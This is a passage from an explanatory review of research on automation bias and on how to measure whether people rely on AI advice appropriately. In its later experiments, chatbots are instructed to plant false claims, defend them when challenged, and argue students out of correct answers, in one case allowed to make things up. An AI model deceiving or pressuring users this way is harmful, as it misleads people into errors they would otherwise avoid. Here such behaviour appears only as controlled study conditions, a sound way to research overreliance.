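Her second argument is that operators lose skill when they only watch. An experienced manual operator makes a few well-judged adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and sends the process swinging around its target. Manual skill deteriorates without practice, so after years of watching a controller, the expert may handle the plant like a novice. Knowledge that people rarely use also becomes harder to recall. And someone who has only been watching lacks a feel for the plant's current state, which Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to acquire. When the machine hands over control in an emergency, the situation is likely to be unusual and to require more skill than normal. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

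A reviewer of AI output faces a version of both problems. Someone who has let a chatbot write all her code for two years may check it carefully and still miss its errors. Bainbridge also points out that a company that installed a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for a task can't expect people to judge which of the computer's decisions are acceptable.

Her paper is a short argument and reports no experiment. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pools 18 experiments and provides the broadest quantitative support. It compares systems by degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine takes over, from a display that only highlights relevant data to a system that chooses an action and carries it out. With a higher degree of automation, people and machines together performed better in routine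 operation but worse when the automation failed. The drop in performance during failures was most likely when the machine selected the action as well as analysing information.

This evidence has several weaknesses as support for the claim that people check better AI less. One is that the 18 experiments concern the degree of automation, not accuracy. A chatbot that makes half as many errors in the same job is no more automated than before, so the experiments don't directly show whether its users would check it less. They may be more relevant to the move from chatbots that answer questions to agents that act by themselves.

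Laboratory failures are also far too frequent to represent those of highly reliable systems. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, discusses systems that fail once in 10 million hours. No experiment can run long enough to study failures that rare. This difference in failure rate may even determine whether people underrate a system or overtrust it. Skitka's students underrated an aid they repeatedly saw fail, whereas operators of these extremely reliable systems tend to overtrust them, according to the review.

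Results from real workplaces are less consistent. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the automation researcher David Kaber, doubt that experiments like those in the meta-analysis can predict performance in a complex system, because such systems behave in ways that simple ones don't. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of railway signallers using real automation at work, only partly replicated the laboratory findings. The signallers who intervened least were those who understood the automation best and had most faith in it, and its perceived reliability mattered less. Intervening rarely is not careless if the reason is that one understands the system. Vasta and Biondi (2025) observe in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that studies of partly automated driving also conflict. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often,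 and others did not.

Making machines less reliable would not necessarily make them safer. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an estimate that once an aid's reliability falls below about 70 to 75%, people may do worse with it than without it, because they keep using it even though it is wrong too often to help. Bainbridge considers making a system fail more often to keep operators alert, but rejects the idea because operators would stop trusting the system.

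### When checking less is reasonable

Checking a good system less may be the best use of limited attention, as it is for the worker in Lijo's model, who rightly spends less time on checks as the AI improves. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a similar objection to complacency research in 2000. An operator who looks exactly as often as the system's failure rate warrants will still miss some failures, so researchers can't prove complacency from a missed failure alone. They would have to show that the operator looked less often than was best. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* includes that standard in its definition of complacency, but notes that researchers have often just counted failures that people missed or were slow to notice. The same objection applies to Skitka's omission errors, because students who let the aid watch the gauges scored five points higher overall than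 students who had no aid.

The objection is strongest when checking takes a lot of effort, errors do little harm and the person knows roughly how often the system fails. It is weaker for the wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment, because students could check one by glancing at another part of the same screen, and they knew that the gauges were always right. If they had been saving their attention for the joystick task, their tracking should have improved, but it was no better than that of students without the aid. Perhaps they preferred to work less hard. That may also be a reasonable choice for a student earning course credit, but it would be hard to defend for a pilot with passengers.

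The objection also fails when the system's record stops being a good guide. An expectation formed over a thousand routine questions is no help with a new kind of question or after a software update, yet nothing feels different to the user.

Even where the objection succeeds, it defends only the person who stops checking. Suppose a hospital buys diagnostic software on the understanding that a doctor will catch its mistakes. If the software is good and the doctor is busy, she may be right to spend her time elsewhere, but the hospital then has no safeguard. Whoever designed the arrangement made the mistake of assuming that a person would keep looking for errors that rarely occur.

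Automation bias also differs from *cognitive offloading*, which means using something outside one's head, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce mental work. People can offload work and still consider other evidence about the result, whereas automation bias involves neglecting that evidence. Suppose a builder multiplying 48 × 17 slips on the keys and gets 8,160. If he thinks "it should be a bit under 1,000" and tries again, he has offloaded the arithmetic but kept the check. If he copies 8,160 into his quotation, although a moment's thought would have shown that it was absurd, he has made a commission error.

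Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing mental arithmetic to calculators is a fairly mild problem because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for reading, writing and judgement, the same skills they need to evaluate an answer. The builder could catch his mistake because he still had a rough idea of the right number. Someone who gives a chatbot a forty-page contract and reads only the summary has no estimate to compare it with. That person may have started by offloading the reading and ended up unable to check the result, even without adopting AI answers wholesale, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

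## Measuring whether people rely on AI appropriately

When someone gives a wrong answer after using AI, the AI may have misled her, or she may have been wrong already. To tell which, researchers need to know what she thought before she saw the AI's answer. In the standard experiment, a participant therefore answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. The researchers know the correct answer to every question and make sure the AI gets some wrong.

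In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their AI classified 86% of such reviews correctly, but for the experiment they chose eight reviews it got right and eight it got wrong. This gave them enough errors to study, but the final scores don't measure how useful the AI would normally be.

### The eight possible outcomes

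The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on the subject, describe three ways of labelling them:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
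| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
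| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

In the traditional view, a person overrelies on AI whenever the advice and her final answer are both wrong, even if her first answer was already wrong and the AI merely agreed with her. This definition comes closest to the factor *a* in the model of harm, the share of a system's errors that people act on. But it attributes some mistakes to the AI that people would have made without it.

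Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view to avoid this problem. They leave out the four combinations in which the person's first answer matched the AI's. If a participant thinks a review is fake, the AI agrees, and she sticks to her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

But measures that leave out cases where the AI agrees with the user can miss some overtrust. Someone with a half-formed wrong belief might have looked further if the AI had not confirmed it. This could matter a lot with chatbots because they tend to agree with their users, as Ibrahim and colleagues note.

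The dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses all eight combinations to assess whether the AI's influence helped or hurt. Its labels are confusing. A person who was wrong and switched to the AI's right answer shows "beneficial overreliance", although the same case is a success under the other two views. "Overreliance" here seems to mean only that the person gave up their own answer for the AI's.

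The table also works well only for questions with two possible answers. On a question with five options, a person and an AI can both be wrong and still disagree. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They count a switch from one wrong option to another as overreliance, and a refusal to switch as correct self-reliance, although the final answer is wrong either way. Schemmer and colleagues' formulas leave such cases out, so similar rates in the two papers don't measure quite the same thing.

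### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues summarise a participant's behaviour with two rates. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

RAIR = cases in which she switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which she was wrong and the AI was right

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the opposite cases, in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

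RSR = cases in which she kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both run from 0 to 1, and someone who always chose the better answer would score 1 on both. A low RAIR means the person often rejected advice that would have corrected them, and a low RSR means they often gave up their own right answer for the AI's wrong one.

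Participants who saw only the AI's verdict on each hotel review had a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72. This means they switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases in which it was right and they were wrong, and in 28% of the cases in which it was wrong and they were right. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people were underrelying on the AI but were good at recognising its wrong advice. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because participants would have got nearly the same scores by switching at random three times in ten. Their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%.

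A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. They switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, which suggests they had some ability to tell the two apart.

So neither rate means much without the other. Bo and colleagues combine them by dividing how often people follow right advice by how often they follow wrong advice:

Ratio = RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR)

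Participants who received ordinary GPT-4o advice on LSAT questions followed it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. The ratio of these two rates is 1.17, only slightly above 1, which would mean that people follow correct and incorrect advice equally often.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Both results are what we would expect if the examples simply led people to follow the AI more.

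### How a less deferential user can do worse

Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right in 60 cases and the person in 40, and nothing about the questions or the answers shows which cases are which. She could follow the AI every time, follow it in 60 cases chosen at random, or never follow it. On average, she would get these results:

| Strategy | RAIR | RSR | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Correct answers |
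|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Follow 60 at random | 0.6 | 0.4 | 24 | 24 | 52 |
| Never follow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

If she follows 60 of the AI's 100 answers at random, she accepts 36 of the 60 right ones and rejects 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so she gets 52 correct.

Suppose an AI answers 60 of 100 two-choice questions correctly, and a person who can't tell which answers are wrong follows it on a random 60% of them. On average, she gets eight more questions wrong than someone who always follows the AI, because each time she overrides it she exchanges a 60% chance of being right for a 40% chance. Yet she looks less overreliant, because she accepts only 24 wrong answers instead of 40. If she follows the AI in a random share *p* of cases, she gets an average of 40 + 20*p* answers right, so she does best when *p* is 1. Schemmer and colleagues agree that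 people should always follow the more accurate source when its errors are random and undetectable. They designed their two measures of reliance for tasks in which people can detect some of the errors.

Overriding the AI pays only if she chooses the cases well enough. Her total number of correct answers is

60 × RAIR + 40 × RSR

and this is more than 60 only if

RSR > 1.5 × (1 − RAIR)

If an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right, a person who accepts every answer also gets 60 right. To do better, she has to reject wrong answers at more than one and a half times the rate at which she rejects right ones. If she rejects half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, she gets 74 correct, 54 by accepting right answers and 20 by rejecting wrong ones.

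Bo and colleagues' participants fell short of this standard. They answered 36.0% of the LSAT questions correctly on their own and 46.1% after seeing the advice. The advice was right half the time, so they would have scored about 50% by copying every answer. With only two such questions each, they had little chance to learn how often the advice was right. The researchers calculate that participants would have scored 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the chatbot had it. That is an optimistic benchmark, since it assumes they could have known which answer was right.

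A score for "appropriate reliance" can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, people who follow it more often will make more right choices overall, even if they follow its right and wrong answers equally readily. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it found no measurable difference between how much the explanations affected people's use of right advice and how much they affected their use of wrong advice, so it warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

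### Separating how often people rely from when they rely

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address this problem by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They begin with the *reliance level*, which is the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then calculate two reference scores:

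- The *rational baseline* is the expected score from always following whichever source is better on average.
- The *rational benchmark* is the expected score of someone who makes the best possible use of all the information in each case.

In the example, always following the AI gives a baseline of 60. The benchmark is also 60, because there is no further information. The *appropriate reliance level* is how often the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI, which is 100% here. By this definition, the person who follows it in 60 cases is underrelying, even though she accepts 24 wrong answers.

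Guo and colleagues point out that the usual way of counting overreliance leads to a contradiction. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, so they would have gained by following the advice more. Yet researchers who look at individual errors find mostly cases in which people accepted wrong advice, and call the problem overreliance. Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker avoids the contradiction, because one wrong answer doesn't prove that a person relied too much.

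To find out why people fall short of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues add a third score, the best that anyone could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the person did. They call it the *mis-reliant rational benchmark*. It splits the shortfall in two:

Reliance loss = rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark

Discrimination loss = mis-reliant benchmark − actual score

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The person who follows 60 answers at random has a reliance loss of 60 − 52 = 8 and a discrimination loss of 52 − 52 = 0, because nobody could have chosen the cases better. Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline to put different experiments on one scale. The gap is zero in this example, so we can use only the raw differences.

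Now suppose that 50 of the 100 questions are about recent events and 50 are about older topics, and that the AI is right on 15 of the recent questions and 45 of the older ones. It is still right on 60 overall, but a careful user can now do better by following it only on the older topics. She would get 45 of those right, plus the 35 recent questions on which her own answer was right, for a total of 80.

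| User | Share of AI answers followed | Correct answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI on older topics only | 50% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows | 100% | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows half at random | 50% | 50 | 0 | 30 |

The person who follows half the answers at random relies on the AI exactly as often as she should, yet she does worst of all. She needs to know that it is weak on recent events, rather than to trust it more or less overall. The person who always follows the AI does rely on it too much, but he also needs to know which cases to doubt. If he became generally more suspicious and rejected half of its advice at random, he would lose ten correct answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the two losses are hard to treat separately in practice.

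Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had compared several ways of explaining an AI's answers to LSAT questions. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but the explanations didn't improve results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little, and that most of the shortfall was discrimination loss.

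The size of the discrimination loss depends on how well an ideal user could have done, which is hard to estimate when every question is different. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues treat each case as if its outcome could have been known from the information the participant had. This sets the benchmark too high and so exaggerates the loss. They say that a more cautious calculation, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

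Their reanalysis of a study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan shows how an experiment can make good judgement almost impossible to detect. Participants again had to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal user would barely have beaten the AI working alone. Because participants could gain almost nothing by choosing when to override the AI, their failure to beat it was not evidence of poor judgement.

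### Too many measures, and too much weight on trust

Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 729 search results and found 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance from what people did. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Thirteen reported a rate of overreliance, but only eight reported a rate of underreliance. If a study measures only overreliance, anything that puts people off AI altogether will look like a success, because it reduces overreliance.

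Eight papers reported the *switch fraction*, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which people change their answer to match the AI's. This measures how much people rely on the AI but not whether they should. In the first worked example, a person who followed the AI in exactly the 60 cases in which it was right would get 100 answers correct, and the person who followed 60 answers at random would get 52, but both would have a switch fraction of 0.6.

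Twenty of the 22 papers studied novices, often people recruited online for a small payment, and seven used a simulated AI. The results may also be a poor guide to how a doctor relies on software she uses every day, when a patient's health is at stake.

Twenty of the papers also asked participants for ratings, such as how much they trusted the AI or how confident they felt. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately, since someone can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. They didn't test this by pooling correlations across the studies, but their reasoning is sound and other results support it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI did follow its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. That accounts for only about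 18% of the differences in how often they followed it, and even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether they followed it in the right cases.

People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they relied on AI appropriately. On the LSAT questions, Bo and colleagues' participants gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or ignored the chatbot than when they were right to follow or ignore it.

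### What is harder to measure with chatbots

Nearly all these measures assume that an answer is either right or wrong and that a person either takes it or leaves it. But people often take part of a chatbot's advice. Bo and colleagues studied this by asking participants to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, and measuring how far they moved towards the chatbot's number:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

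Suppose the jar holds 856 jellybeans. A participant guesses 400, the chatbot suggests 700, and she changes her guess to 475. She has moved a quarter of the way from her first guess to the chatbot's, so the weight of advice is 0.25. The advice was wrong, but it brought her closer to the true count.

How often people are found to rely on a chatbot depends on how far they must move their answers toward its answer to count as relying on it. Bo and colleagues' participants relied on the chatbot in 79.7% of trials if any noticeable movement counts, 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the chatbot's number almost exactly.

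Reliance is even harder to measure when answers are longer. A summary may contain nine accurate claims and one false one, so accepting it is partly right and partly wrong. Researchers can count the false claims that a user keeps, but that gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a misspelt name. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people consult chatbots about life choices, creative work and ethical problems, which have no known correct answer. Someone may well rely too much on a chatbot when deciding whether to leave her husband, but researchers can't calculate her RSR.

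People also choose whether to ask a chatbot at all, whereas the standard experiment gives everyone advice on every question. Suppose a woman consults a chatbot only on subjects where she knows it is reliable, and a man consults it about everything. If both adopt every answer they get, both have a follow rate of 100%. The follow rate doesn't capture the woman's good judgement because she used it in deciding when to ask.

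Many users also have no first answer to compare with their final one, because they ask the chatbot before thinking about the question. Researchers can instead compare people who have the AI with people who don't, as Skitka did in the simulated cockpit, but then they learn only the average effect, not who changed their mind.

Making people answer first may also change how they behave. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. Some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw its prediction together with the question. Those who answered first came closer to the appropriate reliance level, although they were slightly worse at telling when to follow the AI. Bo and colleagues warn that many people may skip thinking for themselves when they use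 AI in everyday life. If so, the standard experiment makes people look less dependent on AI than they are in everyday use.

Payments can instead make people seem to rely on AI more than they do. Bo and colleagues paid one bonus for a correct first answer and another for a correct final answer. They note that an unsure participant could improve her chance of winning at least one bonus by giving two different answers. If her second answer matched the chatbot's, it would have counted as reliance. Their participants also saw fixed advice and couldn't ask the chatbot a follow-up question or look anything up, which are two of the main ways people might catch an error.

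### Looking for overreliance in clicks and keystrokes

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tried to detect overreliance from the way people work with a chatbot. They recruited 77 people from two universities for three tasks: ranking 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. Participants could chat freely with a GPT-4 chatbot and use a search engine.

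The researchers instructed the chatbot to make particular errors and to defend them if challenged. They planted 11 errors in the article task, such as a claim that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article said particulates, and 20 in the trip task, including false admission prices. On both tasks, a participant's overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in her final work. On the ranking task, the score depended on how much worse she did with the chatbot than without it.

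A browser extension recorded scrolling, clicks, typing, copying and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut these recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and looked for groups that came mainly from participants with high or low scores. They describe five patterns:

- **Pasting.** When planning the trip, participants with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. Those with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
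- **Reading the task.** Careful reading at the start was typical of participants with low scores, and never appeared in the groups with high scores.
- **Going back to the chatbot.** In the ranking task, participants with high scores returned to the chatbot's answer for each item. Those with low scores read it and then ranked the items on their own.
- **Editing.** When summarising the article, participants with high scores scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while those with low scores made small changes to particular words and phrases.
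- **Hesitating.** Nine participants with high scores in the ranking task paused for a long time and then typed a question to the chatbot, but went on to adopt its answer.

The people who showed the last pattern seem to have had doubts. One participant reported telling the chatbot why they disagreed, and wrote that "it convinced me". Questioning a chatbot provides no independent evidence about its answer, though it may feel like checking. It was especially unlikely to help in this experiment because the chatbot had instructions not to back down.

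The experiment's design partly creates the link between pasting and overreliance, because anyone who pastes a passage with a planted error and doesn't edit it will hand in the error. If the passage had been accurate, pasting it unedited would have been efficient. The researchers also made the tasks hard enough that participants would need the chatbot to finish within 15 minutes, and warned them that they might be paid less if they didn't use it and take the work seriously. Some of the pasting may therefore reflect the deadline or the instructions more than any belief about the chatbot.

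The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The software produced 154 groups of similar behaviour, of which 54 met the researchers' tests of consistency, and only 18 of those were linked to clearly high or low scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same patterns, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. They suggest that interfaces could prompt people to check the text when these patterns appear, but a warning triggered by frequent pasting would also interrupt people who had already checked it.

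## What people do when a chatbot is wrong

In 2026, two research groups gave people a chatbot that was deliberately or predictably wrong and recorded what they did with its answers. The results come close to measuring *a*, the share of a system's errors that people act on. They are easy to misread because people can follow a wrong answer without relying on the chatbot too much.

### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

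*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants in total solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In these puzzles, the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a mug and a spoon cost £11 together, and the mug costs £10 more than the spoon. Many people say the spoon costs £1, but then the mug would cost £11 and the total would be £12. The right answer is 50p, which anyone can check with a few seconds of arithmetic.

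Participants with access to the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

In Study 1, people worked on puzzles either alone (121 people) or with access to the assistant (238 people). Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the assistant had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. These last two figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it.

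The wrong answers did less damage than the 79.8% figure suggests, because the planted error was one that people tend to make by themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles. If they affected only the people who consulted the chatbot, they caused about 27 extra errors per 100 consultations, far fewer than the 80 wrong answers people adopted. On the same assumption, right answers produced about 46 extra correct solutions per 100 consultations.

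Participants also rated their overall confidence, which averaged 65.3% without the assistant and 77.0% with it. Some of that increase of about 12 points was justified, because the share of puzzles they solved was about 5 points higher on average with access. But confidence was not detectably lower among those who had received more wrong answers.

Study 2 tested whether time pressure makes people defer more to the assistant. All 485 participants had the assistant on every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the assistant and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. People with the time limit adopted 72.3% of the wrong answers they saw, and people with unlimited time adopted a similar 74.6%. But those with the limit found it harder to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Among those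 who had the limit and consulted the assistant at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, 450 people took part online. Some earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct solution, and found out after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% among participants without pay or feedback. They also adopted slightly more of the right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because the study introduced pay and feedback together, we can't tell which made the difference.

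### How accurate the assistant has to be

The assistant in Study 1 was wrong about half the time and people adopted most of its errors, yet on average they did better with it than without it. We can work out how bad it would have had to be to do harm overall. Let *q* be the share of puzzles on which the assistant is right. If people behave as they did in Study 1, their expected accuracy in per cent is

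71.0 × q + 31.5 × (1 − q) = 31.5 + 39.5 × q

This exceeds the 45.8% that people achieved alone when

q > 14.3 ÷ 39.5 ≈ 0.36

So access to the assistant would have helped as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. People were right 45.8% of the time by themselves, so someone who copied the assistant's answers on a random selection of puzzles would have needed it to be right more often than that. The 36% threshold is lower, which means participants used some judgement about when to ask the assistant or believe it.

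If the assistant were right 95% of the time, then by the same formula people would solve 69% of the puzzles and get 31% wrong. Only about 3 of those 31 percentage points would come from puzzles the assistant got wrong. The other 28 would come from puzzles where it had the right answer but people didn't ask for it or didn't use it.

The calculation assumes that people would treat a better assistant as they treated this one. The research on complacency suggests they would check it less. But even if they copied every answer without checking, the threshold would only rise to 45.8%. The formula also counts all errors equally.

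Study 3 allows the same calculation for people with and without an incentive to get the answers right:

| Participants | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

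People with pay and feedback rejected far more wrong answers, but the assistant's errors lowered their performance more, by 18.7 points compared with 11.7. They were much better at solving the puzzles alone, so they had more to lose by following wrong advice. The last two thresholds are rough, because each participant in Study 3 solved only one puzzle without the assistant.

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Gideon Nave says that it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right. He worries that people end up worse off than they would have been without it, and more confident too. In Study 1, people were worse off with the assistant on the puzzles it got wrong, but better off with it over all the puzzles.

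### Film questions and the loss of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people declined to answer, though declining is often sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details seldom appear in online text, so a language model is likely to invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, gave the colour as blue or yellow, but the uniform is red and white.

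In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, either leaving a blank or writing something like "I don't know". Those who could consult the AI declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. In the repeat, the shares were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question.

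| Experiment | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request | ±$0.10 | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, with reminders of the stakes | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, with reminders of the stakes | ±$0.10 | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
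| AI shown automatically | ±$0.10 | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Averaged over the rows without stakes, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that some people must therefore have given up a right answer for a wrong one. If people had used the AI only on questions they would otherwise have left blank, they would have made more errors but kept the answers they already knew.

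People who had AI when nothing was at stake may have been copying nearly every answer. The researchers describe all 18 recorded answers as incorrect, but two (a green turtle and a mostly white uniform) seem acceptable under their own marking key. A participant who copied every answer would therefore have scored about 11% on average, close to what this group scored.

One of the experiments also measured confidence in each answer on a 100-point scale. When the AI was available, confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 without stakes and from 37.7 to 73.5 with stakes.

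Money made people somewhat more careful. In the experiment with reminders, participants requested the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't, and more of their answers were right. But they still answered far too often. Under these rules, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. We calculate from the results that the average participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

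### Following wrong answers and following too much

This behaviour could still be sensible delegation to a tool that participants expected to be reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't be, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know this and had some reason to expect good answers. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three models got the hardest one wrong but were often right about the rest. Someone used to those models might reasonably have expected the embedded AI to get the colour of a football kit right.

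Without stakes, it is even harder to fault the participants. A wrong answer cost them no more than a blank, so an answer with a one-in-ten chance of being right was worth giving. The results with stakes are more worrying, because wrong answers cost people money. But if they sincerely believed that the AI was about 74% likely to be right, answering was the correct decision under the payment rule, and their mistake was overtrusting the AI on these questions. The experiments don't tell us whether the same people would also be too confident about questions that chatbots usually answer correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how willing people are to say "I don't know" when the advice is usually right.

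The puzzles provide better evidence that people check too little, because participants could test an answer without leaving the page. Those who were paid for accuracy and given feedback caught twice as many errors as the other group, so many people in that other group could probably have caught more. But participants who couldn't solve a puzzle lost nothing on average by copying an assistant that was right about half the time, and those who weren't paid for accuracy had little reason to check. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

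People can also accept many wrong answers and still follow an AI too little overall. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of all trials, made up of 20.8% where the advice was correct and 9.7% where it was wrong. Together with the reported rates of appropriate reliance, these figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time and that participants were right to follow or override it about 64% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it.

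The strongest evidence that a chatbot can talk people out of well-founded beliefs comes from an experiment that recorded their answers beforehand. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability. At the end of their third experiment, the AI argued against the correct answer that each student had been most confident in. Students' confidence in those answers had averaged 95%, but 42% switched to the wrong answer after a conversation of up to five minutes. When the AI stated the wrong answer without arguing for it, 17% switched.

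These students had a right answer and good reason to keep it, so their switches are much clearer errors than those on the film questions. But the experiment instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, so it probably misled the students more than an ordinary chatbot would by accident.

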